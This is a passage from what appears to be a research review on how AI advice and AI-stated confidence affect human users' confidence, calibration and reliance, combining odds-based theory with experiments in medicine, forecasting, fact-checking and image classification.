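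Miscalibration can still matter in practice. A doctor who feels 75% sure on hard cases where they are right 69% of the time will ask for help too rarely. A general warning about overconfidence would worsen the doctor's underconfidence on easy cases, whereas information about how hard each case is would address both errors.

Researchers can grade difficulty with one group of people and measure confidence in another, so that the same lucky or unlucky guesses don't affect both measures. They also need to choose cases carefully. Juslin and colleagues found that hand-picked questions and representative samples gave different results even at equal difficulty, so an experiment full of deceptive cases may overstate users' overconfidence in ordinary work.

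### Combining two opinions

Suppose a user is 70% sure of an answer, and an AI that is right 80% of the time gives its own. The ideal way to combine them is to multiply their odds, which are 7 to 3 for the user and 4 to 1 for the AI.

- If they agree, the odds that they are right are 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, or about 90%.
- If they disagree, the odds in favour of the AI's answer are 4 ÷ 7/3 = 12/7, or about 63%.

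The calculation assumes two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, calibrated probabilities, and independent errors, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the user is wrong.

The combined figure depends on each of these assumptions. If 10% of patients have a disease and two readers each give a patient a 10% chance of having it, neither has learned anything beyond the base rate, and the correct combined figure is still 10%. Multiplying their odds would wrongly give about 1%. With four possible diagnoses instead of two, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, agreement justifies about 97% confidence, because two people who are both wrong would usually pick different diagnoses.

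If the AI is miscalibrated, the user has to correct its stated confidence first, for instance by reading "80%" as 65%. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn this correction from experience, but struggle when the AI's scale is reversed so that high confidence means a likely error.

In the example, the user's final confidence should rise by 20 points after agreement but fall by only 7 after disagreement, because a user who disagrees with this AI should switch to its answer. Some unevenness is therefore reasonable when people can switch to a better answer, and it doesn't prove bias. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, agreement raised confidence by 0.96 scale points and disagreement lowered it by 0.09, but this gap alone doesn't show that people refused to take disagreement seriously.

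A user who is always 70% sure gains nothing over this AI, because they should adopt its answer every time and will be right 80% of the time. To do better, they have to reject some of its wrong answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for this, which for independent errors in the present example becomes

accuracy = 0.56 + 0.14 × (share of wrong advice rejected) + 0.24 × (share of right advice accepted)

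In cases where the user and the AI disagree, a user who accepts 90% of the right advice needs to reject more than 17% of the wrong advice to be more accurate than the AI. A user who accepts only half of the right advice in these cases needs to reject more than 86% of the wrong advice.

### When agreement adds little

The least realistic assumption is that the person and the AI make errors independently. A doctor and an AI may both mistake a smudge on an X-ray for a tumour, in which case the doctor learns almost nothing from the AI's agreement.

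Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model evidence as a collection of cues and define the overlap λ as the share of the AI's cues that the user already has. For a user and an AI of equal overall skill, the ideal combination is

final log-odds = (user's log-odds + AI's log-odds) / (1 + λ)

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the earlier result still holds when the cues don't overlap. Suppose the user's evidence supports 70% confidence and the AI's supports 80%. Agreement justifies about 90% confidence if they share no cues, but only about 82% if the user already has half of the AI's cues. If both have the same cues and both arrive at 80%, the user's confidence should stay at 80%. A user who multiplied the odds would wrongly feel 94% sure.

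Kong and colleagues also work out when this double counting makes users less accurate. Take a user who is right 70% of the time, already has three quarters of the AI's cues, and treats all of them as new. In their model:

- An AI that is less than about 64% accurate makes this user worse than they would be alone.
- Between about 64% and 72%, the user and AI together beat either one alone.
- Above about 72%, the AI alone does better than the user with its help.

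If the user gave the AI's evidence half as much weight, the first range would disappear. So some distrust can compensate for double counting, although the AI alone would then overtake the pair slightly sooner.

Estimates of overlap vary widely. Kong and colleagues analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered exam questions with help from one of two 2024 language models. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama model. Users gave the AI about a quarter of the ideal weight, so most should have relied on it more.

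By contrast, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of human and language-model forecasts on one benchmark of real-world events, and 0.22 for predictions of survey experiments. Some of the 0.96 correlation may come from the unpredictability of the events rather than from shared reasoning. If both forecasters give 60% to an event that nobody could have predicted and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by 60 points in the same direction.

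### When a less accurate AI helps more

A less accurate AI may be more useful if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because users can then judge when to ignore it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers derive the conditions under which this happens. Their ideal user has calibrated confidence, knows how often the AI is right at each level of its stated confidence, and takes the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own.

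Let θ be the AI's accuracy and d the distance between its confidence in right and wrong answers, measured on the log-odds scale in standard deviations. If confidence on that scale follows a bell curve for each kind of answer, the user's final accuracy is

c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit(c) − logit(θ)) / d − d/2, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The first part covers cases where users keep their own answer, and the second covers cases where they adopt a correct answer from the AI.

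For a user at 70%, the formula gives:

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Area under the curve for its confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Share of cases where the user follows it | 56% | 78% |
| Its accuracy on those cases | 91% | 78% |
| User's final accuracy | 82% | 76% |

AI A is less accurate than the user, but it helps more than AI B because the user can choose to follow it only when it is likely to be right. A user who knows nothing about the task doesn't get this advantage, because they should always follow the AI and will do best with the more accurate one.

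The result also depends on the user staying 70% accurate on the cases where the AI is unsure, and those cases may well be hard for the user too. If the user were right on only 55% of them, final accuracy with AI A would fall from 82% to 75%.

Li and Steyvers tested the prediction in a two-stage protocol with 110 people, who judged which of four colours was most common in a display of moving dots. Participants averaged 55% accuracy before advice. With advice from an AI that was 66% accurate, they reached 67% when its confidence was uninformative and 78% when its confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. They also reached 78% with an AI that had equally informative confidence but was only 55% accurate. Given each group's starting accuracy, the formula predicts about 82% for the more accurate AI with informative confidence and 78% for the less accurate one, so participants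 used the AI's confidence almost ideally. However, they saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

### When a team can beat its members

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that combining two opinions helps. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate member, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A set of 15 cases shows how following the more confident party can fail:

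| User | AI | Cases | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure | 90% sure, agrees | 9 | Both, in all 9 |
| 60% sure | 60% sure, agrees | 4 | Both, in 2 |
| 60% sure | 90% sure, disagrees | 1 | The user |
| 90% sure | 60% sure, disagrees | 1 | The AI |

Although the user and the AI are each perfectly calibrated and each right on 12 cases, following whichever is more confident gives only 11 right answers, because the more confident one is wrong both times they disagree. Peng and colleagues point to two ways to avoid this problem: independent errors, or records of how often each party is right when they disagree. Under their theorem, a user can also defer to a calibrated AI when it is completely certain, because it is then never wrong.

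People often lack such records for a new AI system. Byun and Wilder ask when a person who doesn't know how well an AI's forecasts track the truth can still be sure of doing better with it than alone. If the AI has at least some minimum skill, errors that are independent or negatively correlated are enough. If errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the user's forecasts that is noise)

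Here γ is the largest covariance between their errors that the user considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If 60% of the variation in a user's forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.6δ, but for a better forecaster with 20% noise, the limit is 0.2δ. So skilled users need stronger evidence about an AI before they can count on it to help. The result applies to numerical forecasts scored by squared error, and it guarantees an improvement over the user's own forecasts but not over the AI's.

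Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, propose that when the correlation between members' errors is above a certain cutoff, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better member. In their example, two members who are each 80% accurate could gain only if the correlation were below 0.8. But for members of equal accuracy a, their formula for the cutoff reduces to a²/(1 − a), which is 3.2 at 80% accuracy. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula wouldn't rule out a gain at any correlation. Guo and colleagues say that the formula is exact only near chance accuracy, which makes the 80% example unreliable.

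The model by Kong and colleagues implies that the gain from working together declines gradually as members share more evidence, rather than a cutoff. Two equal members at 75% accuracy could reach 83% together if they shared no evidence, 78% if they shared half and 76% if they shared four fifths. Guo and colleagues' data are consistent with either a gradual decline or a cutoff. Across about 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, the average gain was 4.2 percentage points for pairings below their proposed cutoff and 0.3 points for those above it. Their analysis leaves out discussion, through which two parties might reach an answer that neither had at first.

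Unequal skill is another obstacle. *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of people looked for an odd patch in two displays. Sharing confidence helped pairs of similar ability, but when one person was much better, the pair's combined judgment was worse than the better person's own.

### Predictions for users

The theory predicts that confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones better on easy cases than on hard ones. In the first example, when difficulty was hidden, the gap between right and wrong answers was 30 points on easy cases and 8 on hard ones. Users who can see that a case is hard should show a smaller hard–easy effect than those who can't. AI advice should cause the most overconfidence on cases that mislead the user and the AI in the same way, because the AI will confirm the user's mistake.

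The predicted effect of *AI confidence* depends on whether the AI agrees with the user. When it agrees, greater AI confidence should always make the user more confident. When it disagrees, the user's final confidence should first fall and then rise as AI confidence increases. For example, a user who is initially 70% confident should keep their answer with 66% confidence if the AI disagrees with 55% confidence, be undecided if it disagrees with 70% confidence, and switch to its answer with 89% confidence if it disagrees with 95% confidence. Averaging results over agreement and disagreement would hide this pattern.

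For *experience*, the same advice should affect novices and experts differently. If experience makes people more accurate and they know it, an independent AI at 80% should change their confidence as follows:

| Initial confidence | Final confidence if the AI agrees | Final confidence if the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 73%, in the AI's answer |
| 90% | 97% | 69%, in their own answer |

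Advice should make a novice more confident whether the AI agrees or disagrees, but disagreement should make an expert much less confident. Agreement should raise the novice's confidence more than the expert's, and the difference should be larger if the user and the AI rely on some of the same cues. Kong and colleagues show that if the AI's cues are a random sample of all the relevant ones, a user who knows a given share of the relevant cues can be expected to know the same share of the AI's. An expert who knows four fifths of the cues should therefore learn less from the AI's agreement than a novice who knows one fifth.

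## Experiments that vary what the AI tells the user

The odds calculation shows how sure a user should be about a case after the AI has answered it. It gives the user no reason to feel surer about the next case before the AI has answered that one. But when researchers vary what the AI displays, users' confidence in their unaided answers also seems to shift.

### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

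Li and colleagues asked 270 people to make 120 income judgments each, in three blocks of 40. Participants worked alone in the first and third blocks. In the second, they gave an initial answer to each case and then saw the AI's prediction and confidence. The AI was right in 80% of those cases and averaged 80.4% confidence, while participants without help were right about 64% of the time.

The researchers measured how far each participant's average initial confidence was from 80.4%. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second blocks. In the third block, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, the distance in the second block averaged 7.9 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5.2, so the decrease between the first two blocks was probably only two or three points.

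The AI's role made no detectable difference to how far participants' confidence moved toward the AI's. Some participants had the AI as an adviser, and others had it as a partner whose answer counted whenever it was the more confident of the two. A third group only watched the AI decide, and their confidence moved as well. Participants who learned after each case whether they had been right shifted less, moving 0.32 standard deviations closer to the AI, compared with 0.53 for those who didn't. In the third block, the shift in the feedback group was no longer statistically significant.

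For most participants, moving their confidence closer to the AI's meant moving it further from their own accuracy. In the second block, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any rise in confidence made their calibration worse. Another 44 were underconfident and could benefit from a rise in confidence until it matched their accuracy. The remaining 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence would have helped them.

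Li and colleagues attribute the shift to imitation. Earlier experiments had found that two people working together tend to converge on a similar level of confidence, and in this study only the human's confidence could change. But every participant saw an AI in the second block, so nobody did all 120 judgments alone. People may grow surer of a task with practice even if they don't get better at it. Since most participants began below 80%, a general rise in confidence would also have brought them closer to the AI.

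The researchers point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise wouldn't explain. But people with unusually high scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to average on the second, so some would have become less confident anyway. The effect of feedback doesn't distinguish imitation from practice either, because learning about one's mistakes should limit a rise in confidence from either cause equally. A group whose AI averaged 60% confidence would have been a better test, because most of its members would become less confident if they were imitating the AI and more confident if practice were the cause.

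The link with *final* confidence is stronger. Among the 90 participants who had the AI as an adviser, average final confidence was within 3.0 points of the AI's average, compared with 7.9 points for initial confidence. The distance was smaller when the final decision matched the AI's (3.3 points) than when it didn't (6.8 points). Participants seem to have adopted the AI's confidence along with its answer. That may have been sensible, because they and the AI were working from largely the same facts about each person, whereas agreement between independent judges would have justified confidence above 80%.

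### A comparison with people who had no AI

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from an August 2019 experiment in which 458 online workers each sorted 100 pictures into ten classes. One group worked without AI, a second saw the answers of an image classifier that was right 77% of the time, and a third also saw how certain the classifier was. The classifier's certainty and the participants' own were both given on a four-point scale from "uncertain" to "certain".

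Average certainty was 3.34 without AI, 3.55 with the AI's answer and 3.42 with its answer and certainty. Accuracy was also higher in the groups with advice, so some of the extra certainty was justified. The researchers' regression shows how the increase was divided between right and wrong answers:

| Group | Certainty when wrong | Certainty when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
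| AI's answer | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| AI's answer and certainty | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

Seeing only the AI's answer made users more certain of their answers, especially the wrong ones. Also showing them the AI's certainty lowered their certainty by 0.35 points when they were wrong, but only 0.08 when they were right. As a result, users' certainty distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than it did without any AI.

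The wrong answers behind these averages may come from different pictures in the two groups, because advice corrects some errors and introduces others. When Taudien and colleagues adjusted for how often unaided people misjudged each picture, the three differences shrank to 0.29, 0.21 and 0.43. Their order stayed the same, but the loss from seeing the bare answer was about half as large.

Taudien and colleagues describe the second group as more overconfident, but a verbal rating scale can't establish overconfidence. The comparison between right and wrong answers doesn't have that problem, and random assignment to groups makes practice an unlikely explanation.

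### High and low certainty on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that checks factual claims. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with the model's verdict and a certainty percentage. The model was right on half of the claims, and its certainty was above 50% on half. Participants could also open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

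In early trials, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true, but participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI. So the researchers instead asked them to choose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", and to rate their confidence in that choice from 1 to 7.

Participants' confidence ratings averaged 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low, a statistically clear but small difference. The effect on reliance was larger: participants used the AI's prediction 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Confidence and reliance can differ because someone who sees an AI verdict with 31% certainty may be very sure that the claim needs more research without having a strong belief about whether it is true.

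The researchers also calculated the certainty percentage in an unusual way, from how widely the model spread its probability over "true", "false" and "not enough information". Participants could easily have misread a verdict of "false" with 31% certainty as meaning that the claim had a 69% chance of being true. Because each claim kept its own certainty figure, the comparison is between four particular claims and four others, and some of the difference may come from the claims themselves.

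Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment as a chapter, so the thesis and the paper count as one piece of evidence.

### When the AI's confidence is misleading

Users who follow an AI's stated confidence do well only if that confidence is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the AI's confidence doesn't follow this pattern. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answered again.

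The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence matched its correctness, so it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and on the other five it had medium confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice when the AI's confidence matched its correctness and by 2 points when it didn't.

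Fregosi and colleagues call the two sets "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" and suggest that participants may have sensed when the AI's confidence was off. A simpler explanation is that participants tended to accept confident advice and reject hesitant advice throughout. That habit helps in every case where confidence fits and fails in every case where it doesn't. The reliance figures support this reading:

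- With right advice, the odds of sticking to a wrong answer, relative to the odds of correcting it, were 0.53 when the AI had high confidence and 5.96 when it had low confidence.
- With wrong advice, the odds of giving up a right answer, relative to the odds of keeping it, were 0.46 when the AI had high confidence and 0.14 when it had low confidence.

Misleading confidence could also do more harm to users who are usually right on their own than the 2-point gain suggests. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so most participants had few right answers that a confident but wrong AI could lead them to abandon. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and the two sets contained different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gap.

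Fregosi and colleagues recorded users' confidence before and after the advice, but they report it only as part of a combined measure of good reliance. Their experiment therefore shows how misleading AI confidence affects decisions, but not how much it changes users' own confidence.

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) reports figures for both. In the study, 780 employees in Türkiye worked on 24 workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier or planning stock, with AI recommendations that were wrong half the time. Participants made a first judgment, saw the recommendation, made their decision and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers treated as 0% to 100%.

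| AI's recommendation | Share correct | Mean final confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 53% | 63% | 11 points |
| Wrong, low confidence | 45% | 56% | 11 points |
| Wrong, high confidence | 40% | 63% | 22 points |

Participants were as sure of themselves after confident wrong advice as after correct advice, but much less accurate. They were 7 points more confident and 5 points less accurate after confident wrong advice than after hesitant wrong advice.

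The Brier scores help show what went wrong. They rose from 0.198 with right advice to 0.230 with confident wrong advice. Mean overconfidence, once squared, accounts for a rise of about 0.039, and the change in accuracy accounts for a fall of about 0.009. Together these explain nearly all of the difference. Confident wrong advice therefore seems to have left people too sure overall, with little sign that their confidence became worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones. (The scores pool all participants, so some of that separation may come from differences between people.)

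These results can't establish that the AI's confidence caused the overconfidence, because each scenario had a fixed recommendation and confidence level. The problems where the AI was confident and wrong may have been more deceptive than the others. Mizrak and colleagues predicted that high confidence would make wrong advice more harmful to accuracy, but the result fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). They also expected participants who did better overall to resist confident wrong advice more, but found no evidence of this.

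### When several AIs agree

Another way to make advice more convincing is to show that several AIs support it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on 50 cases. Each participant judged either incomes, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each AI was right 70% of the time and gave a short written explanation. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice.

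Confidence rose in most conditions, but adding AIs didn't make it rise more. In the dating task, the increase was 0.31 points with one AI, 0.13 with three and 0.21 with five. There was no group without AI, so part of the increase may come from considering the case a second time. In two of the tasks, accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one, rising from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, but five AIs didn't improve it further.

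Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on what people did. The following figures are for panels of three, and cover cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Accepted right advice: split panel | Accepted right advice: unanimous panel | Accepted wrong advice: split panel | Accepted wrong advice: unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 46% | 90% | 40% | 79% |
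| Reoffending | 31% | 54% | 25% | 58% |
| Dating | 37% | 59% | 35% | 68% |

Giving more weight to a unanimous panel makes sense. If the three AIs made independent errors, unanimous advice would be right about 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority 70%. But Tsuchiya and Baba built all three AIs from the same training cases, so unanimity was weaker evidence of correctness than those figures suggest. In two of the three tasks, participants also became at least as willing to accept unanimous advice when it was wrong as when it was right. When participants initially disagreed with the advice, their final accuracy was only 6 to 9 percentage points higher with unanimous panels than with split ones.

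A single dissenting AI therefore helped people keep many right answers, but it also led them to reject good advice. In panels of five, advice still improved accuracy when four AIs agreed, but it brought no significant improvement in any task when they split three to two. However, Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign cases to unanimous or split panels at random. AIs tend to agree on easier cases, which may also differ in how convincing a wrong answer looks.

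In *What's the Difference?*, the self-diagnosis experiment, users' confidence rose far more when a single AI agreed with them than it fell when the AI disagreed. The average effect of advice on confidence therefore depends on how often the AI agrees with the user, and an AI that usually agrees will seem to make people more confident than an equally good one that doesn't.

### What explanations add

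An explanation could make users' confidence more accurate by exposing a weak argument, or it could just make the AI's answer more persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a three-stage test in which participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

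Confidence and accuracy did not change together at either step. Participants may have needed to understand the answer before they could feel sure of it, in which case the later rise in confidence may have been a delayed response to a real improvement in accuracy. Alternatively, a fluent explanation may be reassuring whether or not the answer is right. Average ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers would need to compare the rise in confidence for right answers with the rise for wrong ones.

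Warren and colleagues found no effect of explanations on confidence. They assigned about 70 participants to each of three groups. One group saw reasons for the AI's verdict, another saw reasons for its level of certainty, and the third saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence. Mean confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 on the seven-point scale. The explanations also didn't change how often participants used the AI's prediction when it was wrong.

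Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Warren and colleagues compared separate groups, which makes small effects harder to detect than measuring the same people repeatedly. Their participants were already near the top of the scale. They could also check the AI's verdict against its sources, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants without a real explanation opened all the documents more often (83%) than those who had one (55% and 57%). Explanations may have replaced some of the checking that would otherwise have made people confident.

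Some participants also used the explanations to find mistakes, for instance when an explanation misdescribed a document. Users can do this only when they have access to the evidence. An explanation they can't check is less useful for judging the AI's answer, which may be why it can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

### Initial confidence and the use of advice

Users strongly tend to keep answers they feel sure of. In the three-stage experiment, the odds of adopting conflicting advice fell by 42% with each extra point of initial confidence (odds ratio 0.58). For a user who would accept such advice half the time, one more point of confidence lowers the chance to 37%, two points to 25% and three points to 16%. This fits the mammogram study, in which residents changed their least confident answers far more often than their most confident ones.

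People tend to be surer on easier cases, where they may have better reasons to keep their answer, so the figure doesn't show that confidence alone causes people to reject advice. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would have to change a user's confidence without changing the case or what the user knows about it.

A strong link between confidence and advice-taking can be reasonable. An ideal user would switch to the AI's answer whenever it was more likely to be right than their own, and otherwise keep their own, so their behaviour would change abruptly at one level of confidence. Real users change more gradually, which may be partly because people have different thresholds and partly because they are inconsistent.

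Whether the habit helps depends on how well calibrated the user's confidence is. Among the 90 participants who had an AI adviser in the income experiment, those with a larger calibration error missed more chances to correct a wrong answer (correlation 0.34). They were also misled slightly less often by wrong advice (−0.23). Most participants with poor calibration were overconfident, and overconfidence makes people less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. Since this AI was right 80% of the time, the missed corrections mattered more, and participants with larger calibration errors had somewhat lower final accuracy (−0.22).

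Poorly calibrated confidence reduced accuracy more when a fixed rule used participants' confidence to choose between their answer and the AI's. In the group where the rule chose the answer given with more confidence, the correlation between calibration error and final accuracy was −0.43. People who use the AI only as an adviser can still reconsider a confident answer before deciding, which a fixed rule does not allow.

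### Which effects are large enough to matter

Differences in average confidence look modest when expressed as a share of each scale's full range:

| Comparison | Change in mean user confidence | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer instead of no AI (Taudien and colleagues) | +0.21 on a scale of 1–4 | 7% |
| AI's certainty added to its answer (Taudien and colleagues) | −0.13 on a scale of 1–4 | 4% |
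| High instead of low AI certainty (Warren and colleagues) | +0.25 on a scale of 1–7 | 4% |
| Confident instead of hesitant wrong advice (Mizrak and colleagues) | +0.7 on a scale of 0–10 | 7% |
| After advice instead of before, dating task (Tsuchiya and Baba) | +0.13 to +0.31 on a scale of 0–6 | 2% to 5% |

The same displays changed people's actions far more than their confidence. High AI certainty raised use of the AI's prediction by 16 percentage points in the fact-checking experiment, and unanimous panels raised acceptance of advice by 22 to 44 points. Asking users how sure they feel is therefore a poor way to measure how much an AI influences them. Average confidence can stay almost the same while people change many of their answers, particularly if agreement makes them surer and disagreement makes them less sure.

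The gradual shift towards the AI's confidence is probably too small to affect reliance much. Suppose it raises a user's initial confidence by two or three percentage points. If one rating point is worth about eight percentage points, as on a seven-point scale stretched from 50% to 100%, the odds ratio of 0.58 implies that someone who would have accepted conflicting advice 50% of the time would instead accept it about 46% of the time. The conversion is rough, but even a shift twice as large would change only a few decisions in a hundred. The shift could matter more with an AI that is far more confident than its users have reason to be, which Li and colleagues didn't test.

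Changes in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones matter more. In the picture-sorting experiment, showing only the AI's answer reduced the gap between users' certainty in right and wrong answers by more than a quarter. Showing the AI's certainty as well made the gap larger than it was without AI. Average certainty in the two groups differed by only 0.13 points, so comparing the averages would have missed most of the benefit. That benefit depends on the AI being less certain when it is wrong. In the logic puzzles, where researchers could reverse this relationship from one case to the next, the same kind of display raised accuracy by 20 points in some cases and by almost nothing in others.

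## Studies that grade cases by difficulty

AI advice can help most on cases that users would get wrong alone, but users have to notice which cases those are. If their confidence falls along with their accuracy, they will seek help where they need it. A slightly lower confidence rating on hard cases doesn't show that confidence tracks accuracy, because accuracy may have fallen much further.

### How far confidence falls without AI

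Doctors working alone can be almost as confident on hard cases as on easy ones, even when they are much less accurate. In an American experiment, 118 general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in stages, from the patient's history to test results, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as they went. They correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4. Internists who felt more confident also asked for fewer additional tests, so they may have missed a chance to discover their mistakes.

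Trainees reading X-rays showed a smaller mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested 116 Dutch medical interns on ten chest X-rays. They called an X-ray easy if all three experts diagnosed it correctly and difficult if only two did. Accuracy fell from 65% on easy X-rays to 40% on difficult ones, while confidence fell from 6.34 to 5.41 out of 10. If the ratings are read as percentages, confidence was close to accuracy on easy X-rays and about 14 points too high on difficult ones. Staal and colleagues warn that this pattern could also arise because people tend to choose ratings near the middle of a scale.

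In the same study, interns' average confidence predicted their average accuracy on easy X-rays (R² = 0.18) but hardly at all on difficult ones (R² = 0.02). This contrast is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge, because the test contained only two difficult X-rays and an intern could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them. If every intern had the same 40% chance of getting each one right, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 35 points. The actual standard deviation was 37 points, so there were few real differences in skill for confidence to predict.

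Confidence can also level off as cases get harder. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, 127 physiotherapists assessed three virtual patients with back pain. Their confidence averaged 75.7 on the easy case, 61.9 on the medium one and 62.6 on the difficult one. For the easy patient, 94.5% chose the same diagnosis, but the most popular diagnosis drew only 44.1% for the medium patient and 41.7% for the difficult one. If each patient had one correct diagnosis, most physiotherapists were wrong about each of the two harder patients, yet their average confidence was only 13 to 14 points lower than on the easy case.

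Confidence can reasonably fall less than accuracy when people can't see how hard a case is. The ideal observer in the earlier theoretical example lost 29 points of accuracy between easy and hard cases but only 17 points of confidence, about three fifths as much. The interns' confidence fell a little over a third as much as their accuracy, and the internists' about a sixth as much. These ratios treat rating points as percentages, and the right ratio depends on how visible the difficulty is. Still, hidden difficulty alone can't easily explain the internists' results. They were right on about 31% of the four cases overall but gave an average rating of 6.8. An ideal observer who knew what mix of cases to expect would have an average confidence that matched its accuracy. The internists may have expected cases like those in their ordinary practice, which would be much easier than the two that hardly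 anyone could solve.

### When users grade the difficulty themselves

In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025) compared three possible predictors of accuracy in diagnoses made without AI. In the study, 157 dermatologists and residents made 2,445 assessments of photographs of pigmented patches on the face whose diagnoses had been confirmed by laboratory examination. For each photograph, they chose one of six diagnoses and rated their confidence and the difficulty of the case. They also reported how many years they had used a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin.

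| Comparison | Correct among six diagnoses | Correct on melanoma or not |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident → confident | 40.2% → 52.8% | 61.4% → 78.1% |
| Rated difficult → rated easy | 43.9% → 54.8% | 62.9% → 82.3% |
| Under 1 year → over 8 years of practice | 47.7% → 49.1% | 71.4% → 71.1% |

Years of practice predicted almost nothing about accuracy, although doctors felt confident in 28% of assessments in the least experienced group and 64.5% in the most experienced. Cartocci and colleagues conclude that perceived difficulty matters more than confidence. Their figures make that hard to sustain, since confidence separates right from wrong slightly better with six diagnoses and slightly worse with two. (The methods section describes the difficulty categories back to front, but the results make sense only if "easy" means that doctors found the case easy.)

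The confidence and difficulty ratings also overlap heavily, which is the usual risk when doctors rate difficulty themselves. When doctors were not confident, they rated the case difficult 75% of the time. A doctor can therefore rate a dangerous case "easy" because it looks harmless, and be confident in a wrong answer.

Doctors may have missed some melanomas that looked easy to diagnose. Those with five to eight years of practice recognised 58% of the melanomas they rated difficult, but only 26% of those they rated easy. Doctors with one to four years or more than eight years of practice did better on the melanomas they rated easy, and each category contained few melanomas, so the result may not be reliable. Overall accuracy would hide such a problem, because doctors can score well on "easy" cases by correctly dismissing many harmless patches.

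### Confidence and reliance with AI advice

Experiments with AI advice rarely report users' confidence by case difficulty, as studies of unaided decisions do. Some record confidence but don't break it down by difficulty, and others measure only what users do with the advice.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) gave 132 people 256 pictures to sort into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". The researchers distorted the pictures at eight levels of noise. Participants had an AI's predictions for 192 of the pictures and worked alone on the other 64. They marked each answer with low, medium or high confidence, then saw the correct answer. The AI came in three versions: less accurate than people, about as accurate, and more accurate.

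People were more accurate with any of the three than alone, and their accuracy came close to the share of pictures that the person or the AI, or both, would have got right working alone. The researchers report accuracy at each noise level and for each combination of human and AI confidence, but not how confidence changed with noise. The experiment therefore shows that people used advice well across a range of difficulty, but not whether their confidence fell as much as their accuracy when the pictures were noisier.

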